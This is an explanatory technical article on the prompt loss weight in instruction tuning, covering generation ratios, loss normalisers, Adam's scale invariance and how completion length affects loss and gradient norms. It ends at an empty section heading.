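# Prompt length, completion length and the prompt loss weight in instruction tuning

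## The instruction-tuning loss and the prompt loss weight

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model, which continues text, to answer requests. It is a kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Engineers collect requests with good answers and train the model further on them, using the next-token objective of pretraining. In pretraining, every token of a document usually counts equally. An instruction example contains a request and an answer, but in use the model writes only the answer. The prompt loss weight sets how much, if at all, the request's tokens count in training.

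### One example in tokens

One example asks for the capital of France. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units a model reads, might cut it into these twelve tokens. The probabilities are made-up figures for a model at the start of training.

| Position | Token | Part | Probability the model gave it | Token loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What | prompt | – | – |
| 2 | is | prompt | 0.20 | 1.61 |
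| 3 | the | prompt | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 4 | capital | prompt | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 5 | of | prompt | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 6 | France | prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 7 | ? | prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 8 | Answer | prompt | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 9 | : | prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | Paris | completion | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 11 | . | completion | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 12 | (end token) | completion | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the instruction, any input text, and the template around them, which here is just "Answer:". The completion is the target answer, including the end token, from which the model learns to stop. The token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is 0 for a token the model predicted with certainty and large for an unlikely one such as "capital".

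The first token has no loss because there is no earlier token to predict it from. The twelve tokens therefore give eleven targets, eight in the prompt and three in the completion. The sample code in *Loss Functions*, a documentation page for Thinking Machines' training service Tinker, shifts the sequence by one token, so that the input is every token except the last and the targets are every token except the first. The model thus predicts "Paris" at the position of the colon, the last token of the prompt.

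The generation ratio is the length of the completion divided by the length of the prompt, here 3/9 or 0.33. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) introduced the measure in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They call data with a ratio below 1 short-completion data and the rest long-completion data, though they say they have no particular justification for drawing the line at 1. They define the ratio for a whole dataset as a mean, but the values they report are close to mean completion length divided by mean prompt length. The instruction data for Alpaca, an early open instruction-tuned model, average about 20 prompt tokens and 65 completion tokens, a ratio of 3.27. Databricks' Dolly dataset has a ratio of 0.83. The prompt counts include only the instruction and the input, so a long fixed template would make the actual ratio lower.

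### The weighted loss

Every scheme for counting prompt and completion tokens is a case of one formula:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{N}, \qquad \ell_i = -\ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the token loss at position $i$, the loss on token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it, for a model with parameters $\theta$. The weight $w_i$ sets how much that token counts, and the normaliser $N$ divides the weighted sum. Training changes $\theta$ to lower $L$.

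Instruction tuning usually uses completion-only loss, which gives prompt tokens weight 0 and completion tokens weight 1. Full-sequence loss gives both weight 1. The prompt loss weight (PLW) is the weight on each prompt token when each completion token has weight 1, and it can also take any value between 0 and 1. When the loss is normalised by the sum of the weights, the example gives these values.

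| Setting | PLW | Weighted sum | Normaliser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion-only | 0 | 1.27 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Fractional | 0.1 | 2.74 | 3.8 | 0.72 |
| Full-sequence | 1 | 15.92 | 11 | 1.45 |

All three rows describe the same model with the same predictions. The loss more than triples from the first row to the last only because the question tokens are harder to predict than the answer tokens. A lower training loss under one setting is therefore no evidence that the setting is better. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends instead comparing the answers the trained models generate on held-out instructions.

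The sum of the weights is only one possible normaliser. The code in Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* multiplies each token loss by its weight and sums the results without dividing. Baseten's *loss functions*, from another training service, offers either a plain sum or division by the number of positions with nonzero weight. At a PLW of 0.1, that number would be 11, whereas the sum of the weights is 3.8.

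### What a loss mask removes

A loss mask sets some tokens' loss weights to zero. In practice, a program copies the token sequence to make the labels, then overwrites the masked positions with −100. PyTorch, the software library used for most of this training, skips those positions by default, both when summing the losses and when counting the tokens to divide by. In the France example, the labels are nine entries of −100 followed by "Paris", the full stop and the end token.

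A loss mask only excludes the prompt tokens as prediction targets, so training does not push the model to predict "France" after "What is the capital of". As Raschka explains, the prompt stays in the input and the completion tokens can attend to all of it. Loss masks can be confused with transformers' attention masks, which stop one position from attending to another.

Completion-only loss still trains the model to read prompts, but only to the extent that reading them helps it predict the answer. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector for every token, and attention lets later positions use the vectors of earlier ones. The prediction of "Paris" therefore depends on the vector for "France", which depends on the model's parameters. When training computes how to make "Paris" more likely, the gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter) runs back through the vectors of the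 prompt tokens to the parameters that produced them.

Raschka notes that the model still has to run the forward pass over a masked prompt and use memory for it. The network's last step, which turns each vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, is a small exception. By default, the trainer described in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of the company's open-source library TRL, skips this step for masked positions, which lowers peak memory use.

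The case for masking rests mostly on how the model is used. An application supplies the system text and the user's question, and developers judge the model on what it writes after them. Raschka nonetheless treats masking as a choice of objective. Full-sequence loss suits a model that should be able to write every part of the text, such as a dialogue model that generates both sides of a conversation, and he allows that it can be a practical baseline on a small, uniformly formatted dataset.

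The exact end of the mask matters most when completions are short. Many training programs shift the labels by one position internally. If a developer shifts them again by hand, the first completion token can drop out of the loss. In the France example that token is "Paris", the only one of the completion's three tokens that carries the answer. For conversations with several turns, the developer must also decide whether to train on the assistant's earlier replies or use them only as context for the final one.

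### OpenAI's parameter and its removal

OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which customers used to train their own versions of GPT-3, let any customer set the prompt weight through a parameter named `prompt_loss_weight`. Its default was 0.01, at which a hundred prompt tokens count as much as one completion token. Huerta-Enochian and Ko reproduce OpenAI's explanation that the parameter could "add a stabilizing effect to training when completions are short". OpenAI also suggested a lower weight when prompts were extremely long relative to completions, so that training would not emphasize learning the prompt too much. The two suggestions are hard to follow together because short completions often come with relatively long prompts.

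Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no study supporting the stabilising claim and later tested it themselves. They found a few uses of the parameter. Kozachek fine-tuned GPT-3 with a weight of 0.1 and gave no reason for it, while Dodgson and colleagues kept the default. Wang and colleagues, working on the Self-Instruct method for generating instruction data, got their best results with 0. Wutschitz and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 on a next-sentence prediction task and got better results with 0.5. These reports cover different tasks and too few values to support a recommendation.

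OpenAI removed the parameter when it retired the endpoint that supported it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced a replacement endpoint on 22 August 2023 and shut down the old one on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for the replacement, lists batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and the number of passes over the data as the general hyperparameters. Huerta-Enochian and Ko could not find out why OpenAI had removed the prompt weight. They also could no longer run OpenAI's implementation, so their results concern a general version of PLW that they wrote themselves. In July 2024, Farivar (2024), in *how do I change the prompt loss weight when fine tuning*, asked on a Microsoft forum how to set it in Azure's version of the service, and someone replied by pointing to the three hyperparameters Farivar had already named.

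People who trained open models had never had a built-in way to set a PLW between 0 and 1. Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard open library for language models, only let users mask a token with −100 or leave it in. A user of the company's forum raised this in *Prompt loss weight instead of masking in generative models*, contrasting it with the PLW of 0.01 used in GPT-3 training and asking whether anyone had tried other values. Huerta-Enochian and Ko had to modify the library for their experiments. The change is small. The program takes the separate token losses instead of their average, multiplies each by its weight, and does the averaging itself. The need to write this code probably explains in part why so much published work compares only PLWs of 0 and 1.

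### What current tools do by default

TRL's default loss depends on how the user has stored the data. According to Hugging Face's SFT trainer documentation for version 1.12.0, if the user leaves `completion_only_loss` unset, the trainer computes the loss only on the completion for datasets with separate prompt and completion fields, and on the full sequence for datasets that hold plain text or a single list of messages. A separate option, `assistant_only_loss`, restricts the loss to the assistant's messages and is off by default. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a user asks what colour the sky is and the assistant answers that it is blue. By default, the loss covers only the answer if this exchange is stored as a prompt and completion, but it also covers the question if the exchange is stored as one list of messages.

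Together AI, a company that fine-tunes open models for customers, has a different default for the message format. According to its *Data preparation*, the service computes the loss only on assistant messages in conversations and only on the completion in prompt–completion pairs. The `train_on_inputs` setting controls this. Its default, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*, is "auto", which masks the input in both of those formats but trains on all of a plain text file. A team that moves a file of conversations from TRL to Together AI without changing any settings therefore switches from full-sequence loss to loss on only the assistant messages.

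Several services still accept fractional weights, though often not on prompt tokens. Together AI accepts a fractional weight on a whole example but only 0 or 1 on a single message. Fireworks AI's *Weighted Training*, which covers reinforcement fine-tuning (training on scored outputs), describes the same arrangement and also allows negative weights on whole examples. A weight on a whole example cannot replace a PLW, because it scales the prompt and completion equally. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes the company's remaining control, a weight of 0 or 1 on individual assistant messages. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

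Only services that let users set the weight of each token permit a true PLW. In Tinker, the user passes a list with one weight per target token. Thinking Machines' example uses 0.0 for the prompt and 1.0 for the completion, and its documentation describes supervised weights as either 0 or 1. However, the code accepts any decimal number and multiplies each token's loss by its weight, so replacing 0.0 with 0.01 would restore OpenAI's old default. Baseten accepts a similar list as an option.

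### The recurring benchmarks

Experiments on these settings often use three benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. AlpacaEval 1.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model compares the trained model's answer with that of a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10.

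MMLU requires almost no writing, whereas well-developed answers score better on the other two, so a change in the loss can easily move the scores in different directions. The judges are also imperfect. Huerta-Enochian and Ko cite agreement with human evaluators of about 71% for GPT-4, the default judge in AlpacaEval 1.0, and about 65% for Mixtral 8x7B, the open model they used instead to save money. Both are biased towards longer answers, GPT-4 more strongly. A training setting that only lengthens a model's answers can therefore raise its AlpacaEval score.

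## How the length ratio and the normaliser divide the gradient

The PLW sets the weight of one prompt token. The weight of the whole prompt also depends on how many tokens it contains, so with the same PLW, the prompt can make up a small part of the loss on one dataset and nearly all of it on another. With some normalisers, changing the PLW also changes the weight of the completion.

### The prompt share

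Take an example with $P$ prompt tokens and $C$ completion tokens, and write $w$ for the PLW. The prompt tokens together carry a weight of $wP$ and the completion tokens a weight of $C$. The prompt share is the fraction of the total weight that falls on the prompt:

$$s = \frac{wP}{wP + C} = \frac{w}{w + R}, \qquad R = \frac{C}{P}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $P$ gives the second form, in which $R$ is the generation ratio. Making both the prompt and the completion ten times as long therefore leaves the prompt share unchanged.

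Two of the datasets that Huerta-Enochian and Ko used are near opposite extremes of the length ratio. In much of AlpacaDataShort, the task is to guess the instruction behind a given text, so prompts average 179.3 tokens and completions only 14.6. AlpacaDataCleaned, a corrected version of the Alpaca data, averages 20.6 prompt tokens and 162.7 completion tokens. These lengths give the following prompt shares.

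| PLW | AlpacaDataShort | AlpacaDataCleaned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.242 | 74.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 11.2% |

According to a curve that Huerta-Enochian and Ko fitted to their results, the best PLW for AlpacaDataShort is 0.242. Even at this low value, the prompt gets three quarters of the loss weight. OpenAI's old default of 0.01 gives the prompt about the same share on AlpacaDataShort as full-sequence loss gives it on AlpacaDataCleaned.

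The prompt and the completion have equal shares when $wP = C$, so the PLW must equal the generation ratio $R$, which is 0.081 for AlpacaDataShort and 7.9 for AlpacaDataCleaned. Since the PLW normally stays between 0 and 1, the prompt cannot reach half the weight on any dataset whose completions are longer than its prompts. More generally, a prompt share of $s$ requires a PLW of $Rs/(1-s)$. A 10% share requires a PLW of 0.009 on AlpacaDataShort and 0.88 on AlpacaDataCleaned.

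A proportional change in the PLW also shifts the prompt share most when the prompt and completion shares are nearly equal. On AlpacaDataShort, halving the PLW from 1 to 0.5 lowers the prompt share only from 92.5% to 86.0%, whereas halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it from 55.1% to 38.0%. An experiment on short completions that tried only PLWs of 0, 0.5 and 1 would therefore test no prompt share between 0% and 86%.

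### From token weight to gradient

These percentages are for all the tokens in a dataset pooled, and individual examples can differ greatly from them. In AlpacaDataShort, the standard deviation of the input length is 151.7 tokens, almost as large as the mean of 162.3. At a PLW of 0.1, the prompt share of an example with a 15-token completion is 12% if the prompt has 20 tokens and 73% if it has 400.

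The lengths also leave out template text. At PLW 1, a 40-token template would raise the prompt share only from 92.5% to 93.8% on AlpacaDataShort, but from 11.2% to 27.1% on AlpacaDataCleaned, where it would triple the prompt length. Measuring the actual share requires counting tokens after applying the template.

A larger difficulty is that tokens often have different gradients, so a share of the token weight need not equal the same share of the gradient. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to its own score is $-(1-p)$. The derivative's magnitude is therefore 0.05 for a token predicted with probability 0.95, and 0.99 for one predicted with probability 0.01. In the France example, full-sequence loss puts 73% of the token weight on the prompt (eight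 targets of eleven), but the prompt accounts for 92% of the summed loss and about 83% of the summed magnitudes of these derivatives.

Real prompts are also harder to predict than real completions, at least at the start of training. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, compared the average log-probability per token of prompts and completions in Tülu-v2, a large instruction dataset. The pretrained models they examined gave prompts a lower average than the completions that followed. Early in training, the prompt's share of the gradient is therefore probably larger than its share of the weight. Template text has the opposite effect, because a model soon learns to predict wording that never changes, and the gradient from that wording shrinks towards zero.

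The balance can also shift a lot during a run. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured it for agents, whose training text mixes the agent's own actions with observation tokens, the text a terminal returned. Observation tokens made up about 45% of the corpus. When the loss covered both kinds of token, the observation gradient settled at about half the size of the action gradient. When the loss covered only actions, the observation gradient grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient, because the model had learned to predict the actions but not the observations. The two gradients also pointed in similar directions at first and became nearly perpendicular within 10 to 20 steps. The prompt share is easy to calculate and useful for comparing settings, but finding how the gradient actually divides requires computing the two parts separately, as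 Zhang and colleagues did.

### Three normalisers

The normaliser divides the prompt and completion terms by the same number, so it changes the size of the loss but not the prompt share. Let $S_P$ and $S_C$ be the sums of the token losses over the prompt and over the completion.

| Normaliser | Loss at PLW 0 | Loss at a PLW $w$ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | $S_C$ | $wS_P + S_C$ |
| Non-zero count | $S_C / C$ | $(wS_P + S_C)/(P + C)$ |
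| Weighted count | $S_C / C$ | $(wS_P + S_C)/(wP + C)$ |

Thinking Machines' training service uses the plain sum. *Tulu 3* (2024) also uses it, and notes that removing the denominator "requires an adjustment to learning rates". Chatterjee and colleagues, who weight the prompt and completion separately, divide by the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Zhang and colleagues, who weight observation tokens instead of prompt tokens, divide by the weighted count because, they say, this preserves the scale of the loss as the weight changes.

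A model with a loss of exactly 1 nat on every token shows how the normaliser affects the loss. With the mean lengths of AlpacaDataShort, raising the PLW from 0 to 0.01 increases the summed loss from 14.6 to 16.4. Dividing by the weighted token count gives 1 in both cases. Dividing by the number of tokens with non-zero weight gives 1 at a PLW of 0 but 0.085 at 0.01, although the model is the same and the prompt receives only a tenth of the total weight.

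The drop occurs because the non-zero count leaves out the prompt tokens at PLW 0 but counts each of them in full at any positive PLW, however small. The completion's term therefore goes from $S_C/C$ to $S_C/(P+C)$, which divides it by $1 + P/C$. This divisor is 13.3 for AlpacaDataShort and 1.13 for AlpacaDataCleaned. With the weighted count, the divisor is $1 + wP/C$, which rises gradually from 1 as $w$ increases. The next table gives the divisor for each normaliser on AlpacaDataShort, relative to completion-only loss.

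| PLW | Plain sum | Non-zero count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 13.3 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 13.3 | 2.23 |
| 0.242 | 1 | 13.3 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

This matters when someone compares a masked prompt with a lightly weighted one. Under the non-zero count, a run at PLW 0.01 trains a little on the prompt, but it also gives the completion a much smaller coefficient than a run at PLW 0 does. If the optimiser turns a smaller loss into smaller steps, the run at 0.01 learns the completions more slowly, and the experimenter may attribute the result to the prompt tokens. Comparisons among positive PLWs avoid this problem because the divisor stays at 13.3. Comparisons on data with long completions also avoid it, because a change of 13% is small compared with the usual uncertainty about the best learning rate. The change is largest for short completions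 with long prompts, and OpenAI recommended a small positive weight for short completions.

### Why Adam cancels a constant factor

Whether a smaller loss leads to smaller steps depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The usual choice for language models is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or its close relative AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

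$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the first steps. Adam corrects this by computing $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then changes the parameter:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

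Now multiply the loss by a constant $c$ for the whole run. Every gradient becomes $c$ times as large, so $\hat m$ grows by the factor $c$ and $\hat v$ by the factor $c^2$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{c\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v_t}} = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

At the first step, $\hat m$ is $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g^2$, so the parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down, whether the gradient is 0.002 or a thirteenth of that. Dividing the loss by 13.3 also leaves every later step unchanged.

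Adam cannot cancel the balance between the prompt and the completion. Let $G_P$ and $G_C$ be the gradients of $S_P$ and $S_C$, and let the two parts have weights $w_P$ and $w_C$. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{w_P G_P + w_C G_C}{N} = \frac{w_C}{N}\left(\frac{w_P}{w_C}\,G_P + G_C\right)$$

The factor in front, $w_C/N$, drops out if it stays constant. The PLW, $w_P/w_C$, remains inside the bracket and affects the direction of the update.

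An experiment on forecasting models illustrates the same separation between overall size and relative weight. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three artificial series whose scales gave their gradients weights of 1, 10 and 100. The model learned the series with the largest scale 50 times faster than the one with the smallest. The gap persisted when the researchers matched the gradient's overall size to that of a run with equal weights.

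Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also shrinks the completion's part of each step as the prompt share $s$ grows, even under the plain sum. The plain sum keeps the completion's coefficient at 1, but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ includes the prompt's gradient. In a simplified case where every token pushes a parameter in the same direction with the same strength, the parameter moves by about $\alpha$ per step, and the completion supplies $1 - s$ of that movement. On AlpacaDataShort this is 89% at a PLW of 0.01 and 7.5% at a PLW of 1. In this case Adam behaves as though the loss were normalised by the weighted count.

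### Where the cancellation fails

Many training programs clip the gradient before Adam receives it. If the gradient's norm (its length) exceeds a cap, the program scales the gradient down to the cap. *ParaThinker* (2025) uses a cap of 0.5 for fine-tuning. Suppose two batches have gradient norms of 2 and 0.4. Clipping at 0.5 changes them to 0.5 and 0.4, so the two batches count almost equally. If the normaliser first divides both by 13.3, neither reaches the cap, and the first batch keeps five times the norm of the second. The plain sum produces gradients so large that a cap chosen for averaged losses may clip every batch. Adam still removes any factor common to all batches, but by then clipping has changed their relative sizes.

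The constant $\epsilon$ matters for parameters with very small gradients. Dividing the loss by 13.3 shortens Adam's step by only about 1% for a steady gradient of $10^{-5}$, but by more than half for one of $10^{-7}$, because $\epsilon$ is then larger than the reduced gradient. *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found in image-classification experiments that the usual $\epsilon$ was small enough to keep AdamW's updates nearly independent of the gradient's scale. The paper did not test language models.

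Zhuang and colleagues also point to weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. AdamW applies it separately from the gradient, so a constant factor in the loss still cancels. An older method adds the pull to the gradient before Adam computes its averages. Dividing the loss by 13.3 then makes the pull 13.3 times stronger relative to the loss, which changes the trained model.

Normalisers vary between batches, and a factor that varies this way does not cancel either. The figure of 13.3 comes from mean lengths. Moving from PLW 0 to a small positive PLW under the non-zero count divides the completion's term by 6 in a batch whose prompts are 5 times as long as its completions, and by 21 in a batch where they are 20 times as long. This multiplies the first batch's weight relative to the second by 3.5. The length ratio varies less between large batches that mix many examples, so the factor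 is closer to constant.

Adam passes on part of such a variation because its two averages react at different speeds. With the default settings, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ roughly the last 1,000. If a parameter has had a gradient of 1 for a long time and one batch brings a gradient of 3.5, $m$ rises by 25% and $\sqrt{v}$ by less than 1%, so the step grows by about 24%. *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of this effect. In their analysis, a fixed factor has no influence, while a changing one enters the update through a term proportional to the difference between the two memory lengths. That term disappears when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, although past gradients still affect the update in other ways. Batch-to-batch variation may be part of the reason the Tülu 3 developers had to adjust their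 learning rate, because a plain sum grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

Plain gradient descent does not cancel a constant factor in the loss. It subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so dividing the loss by 13.3 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 13.3. With the non-zero count as the normaliser, an experimenter moving from PLW 0 to PLW 0.01 on AlpacaDataShort would have to multiply the learning rate by 13.3 to keep the completion's contribution the same.

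With Adam or AdamW, the ratio of the prompt weight to the completion weight is therefore mainly what matters. Weights of 0.2 on the prompt and 0.4 on the completion should train nearly the same model as weights of 0.5 and 1, provided that clipping and $\epsilon$ have little effect. Copying a PLW from one dataset to another is less safe, because a PLW of 0.1 gives the prompt most of the weight on AlpacaDataShort and almost none on AlpacaDataCleaned, and no normaliser or optimiser corrects for that difference.

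## What the loss on a short or a long completion measures

Even under completion-only loss, models with equal losses can differ greatly in whether they have the right answer. A model with a mean loss of 0.75 nats on a one-letter answer may be guessing, while a model with the same loss on a page of text may have the answer right and be uncertain only about the phrasing.

### Summed loss and mean loss

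The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a completion of $C$ tokens,

$$S_C = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\ell_i = -\ln p_\theta(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt}), \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{S_C}{C}$$

The summed loss $S_C$ is the negative log-probability of the exact answer. No token loss is negative, so the sum never decreases as the answer gets longer. At an average of 0.5 nats per token, a 10-token answer has a summed loss of 5 nats and a probability of 0.7%. A 200-token answer has a summed loss of 100 nats and a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. The long answer can still be a good one, because the probability is spread over a great many wordings of the same answer.

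The mean loss $\bar\ell$ removes this growth. Its exponential is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A mean loss of 0.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 1.65 for an answer of any length. However, each token contributes only $1/C$ of its loss to the mean.

Preference training raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that DPO, the standard method, sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while its variant SimPO averages them. Studies of instruction tuning that score single examples mostly use the mean.

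### A decision and its wording

Suppose a four-option question has the answer B. The model gives B a probability of 0.25, the chance level, and then gives the end token 0.9, so the token losses are 1.39 and 0.11 nats. In a second version, B opens a 200-token answer that explains the choice, and the other 199 tokens have an average loss of 0.5 nats. The table shows what happens when the model learns the letter perfectly and nothing else changes.

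| | Letter and end token | Letter and 199 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss before | 1.49 | 100.89 |
| Summed loss after | 0.11 | 99.50 |
| Mean loss before | 0.75 | 0.504 |
| Mean loss after | 0.05 | 0.498 |
| Fall in the mean loss | 0.69 | 0.007 |

The summed loss falls by 1.39 nats in both cases, but the mean loss falls a hundred times as far on the short answer. The loss on the short answer therefore measures the choice of letter, while the loss on the long answer mostly measures wording. The long answer's mean loss would fall by the same 0.007 if the model learned nothing about the letter but its average loss on the other tokens dropped from 0.5 to 0.493. A confident mistake is just as hard to see in the long answer's loss. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of only 0.01, the mean loss is 2.36 on the short answer and 0.52 on the long one.

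The loss on the explanation that follows the letter barely reflects the mistake. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, not from its own output. It is therefore given the letter B before it predicts the explanation of B, and can predict that explanation well even if it would have chosen C. If the reasoning comes first and the letter last, the reasoning contains the decision, and the letter may then be easy to predict.

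A short completion's loss does not always measure the decision either. A model that has seen few one-letter answers may give the end token a probability of 0.01 after the letter. The mean loss over the two tokens then starts at 3.00. Learning to stop lowers it to 0.75, even though the model is still guessing the letter.

### High losses on the first token and the end token

In real data, the range of losses is higher at both ends for short completions than for longer ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of 1,000 Dolly examples with different completion lengths. The mean loss ranged from 2 to 12 nats for completions of 4 to 9 tokens, and mostly from 1 to 4 nats for those of 40 to 49 and 173 to 321 tokens.

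Wang and colleagues then plotted the loss token by token for nine short and nine middle-length examples. The loss was high on the first token of the answer and on the end token of the short answers, but looked normal in between. They attribute the high loss on the first token to the lack of earlier answer text, since an answer can open in many ways. They attribute the high loss on the end token to the model's training. It has learned from mostly longer answers to predict more text, so it gives an end token after a few words a low probability.

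A simple formula shows how length dilutes the two spikes. If the first token has loss $f$, the end token has loss $e$, and the tokens between them average $b$, then

$$\bar\ell = b + \frac{(f-b)+(e-b)}{C}$$

With made-up values of $f=4$, $e=6$ and $b=1$, the mean loss is 2.33 for a completion of 6 tokens, 1.18 for 45 tokens and 1.03 for 240. If the expectation of length is the cause, $e$ should also be smaller for longer completions, which would widen the gap. The mean over a few tokens also varies more from example to example than the mean over hundreds, which probably explains part of the wide range in the shortest group.

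The spikes are clear in the plots, but their explanation is less certain. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model on data with a different mix of lengths to see whether the end-token spike moved. Short answers also often start with the answer itself, such as a name or a date, so the loss on the first token may be high because the question is hard rather than because the response could open in many ways.

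The same dilution occurs inside long completions. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the written reasoning of large models into steps and measures how well a smaller model predicts each one. Two of the steps open with "But again". One has 8 tokens and a mean loss of 2.15 nats, and the other has 67 tokens and a mean loss of 0.41. The first token is improbable in both, with losses of 6.69 and 5.48, but it adds 0.84 nats to the mean of the short step and only 0.08 to that of the long one. The long step nevertheless has the higher summed loss, about 27 nats compared with 17 for the short one.

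Later tokens are also easier to predict because the model has more of the answer as context. When the same researchers divided whole responses into 20 bins by position, the average log-probability rose steadily from the beginning to the end. Long completions contain more of these easier tokens.

Dividing by length does not make a score independent of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, showed this for model-generated text. They fitted straight lines to several uncertainty scores against output length, on random subsets of 2,000 items each from translation, summarisation and arithmetic datasets. The summed score rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy, both designed to correct for length, fell. In translation, quality barely changed with length, so differences in quality did not explain the trends. In arithmetic, longer answers were less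 accurate, but the averaged scores indicated more confidence in them. Vashurin and colleagues remove the trend by subtracting the fitted line, which leaves the part of each score that length does not predict.

Sometimes, however, length is informative. *TokUR* (2025) tested scores for detecting incorrect reasoning on three mathematics datasets and found that dividing the log-likelihood by length made detection worse. Length alone did about as well as some of the purpose-built scores, because longer solutions were more often wrong. Whether to correct for length depends on whether length is a sign of what the score should detect or unrelated to it.

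### How the gradient norm falls with length

The gradient of the mean loss is the average of its tokens' gradients, so length affects it as well. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) encountered this while building *LESS*, a method that chooses instruction data by comparing the gradient of each candidate example with the gradient of a few examples from a target task. They found that the norms of the gradient and of Adam's update both fell as the completion got longer.

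They offer a simple model of the cause. Suppose each token's gradient equals a common vector $\mu$ for the whole completion plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging cancels the noise but keeps the common part, so the expected squared norm is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{C}$$

Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is really independent, because the tokens of a text are related to one another.

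Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) later measured this decline in *In Good GRACEs*, while trying to predict which large model's answers would best train a given small model. The norm of the small model's gradients on the candidate answers fell roughly as $1/\log C$. They attribute this to longer answers having a larger fraction of unimportant tokens, which add little to the gradient. The next table compares this rate with two others, taking the norm at 10 tokens as 1.

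| Completion length | $1/\log C$ | Independent token gradients, $1/\sqrt{C}$ | One token supplies everything, $1/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The measured decline is much slower than it would be if the gradient came from a single decisive token or were independent noise, so many tokens of a long answer must push the parameters in partly similar directions.

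Summing the loss reverses the effect of length. If the norm of the average gradient falls as $1/\log C$, the norm of the sum grows as $C/\log C$, a fivefold increase from 10 tokens to 100. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) derives a related result for reinforcement learning with one reward per response: if the gradients of different tokens do not tend to oppose one another, the expected squared norm grows at least linearly with length. A tenfold increase in length then increases the norm by a factor of at least $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so the measured rate, a factor of five, is compatible with the theory. Switching from the mean to the sum therefore moves the advantage from short completions to long ones. When a batch contains both, the effect depends on how the program averages across examples.

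The logarithmic rule is an empirical fit to worked solutions of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, answers averaged between 138 and 332 tokens, depending on the model that wrote them. Panigrahi and colleagues correct for length by multiplying each gradient by $\log C$. This factor is zero for a completion of one token, so the correction would erase the example and is unsuitable for one-letter answers.

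### Data selection and risk scores

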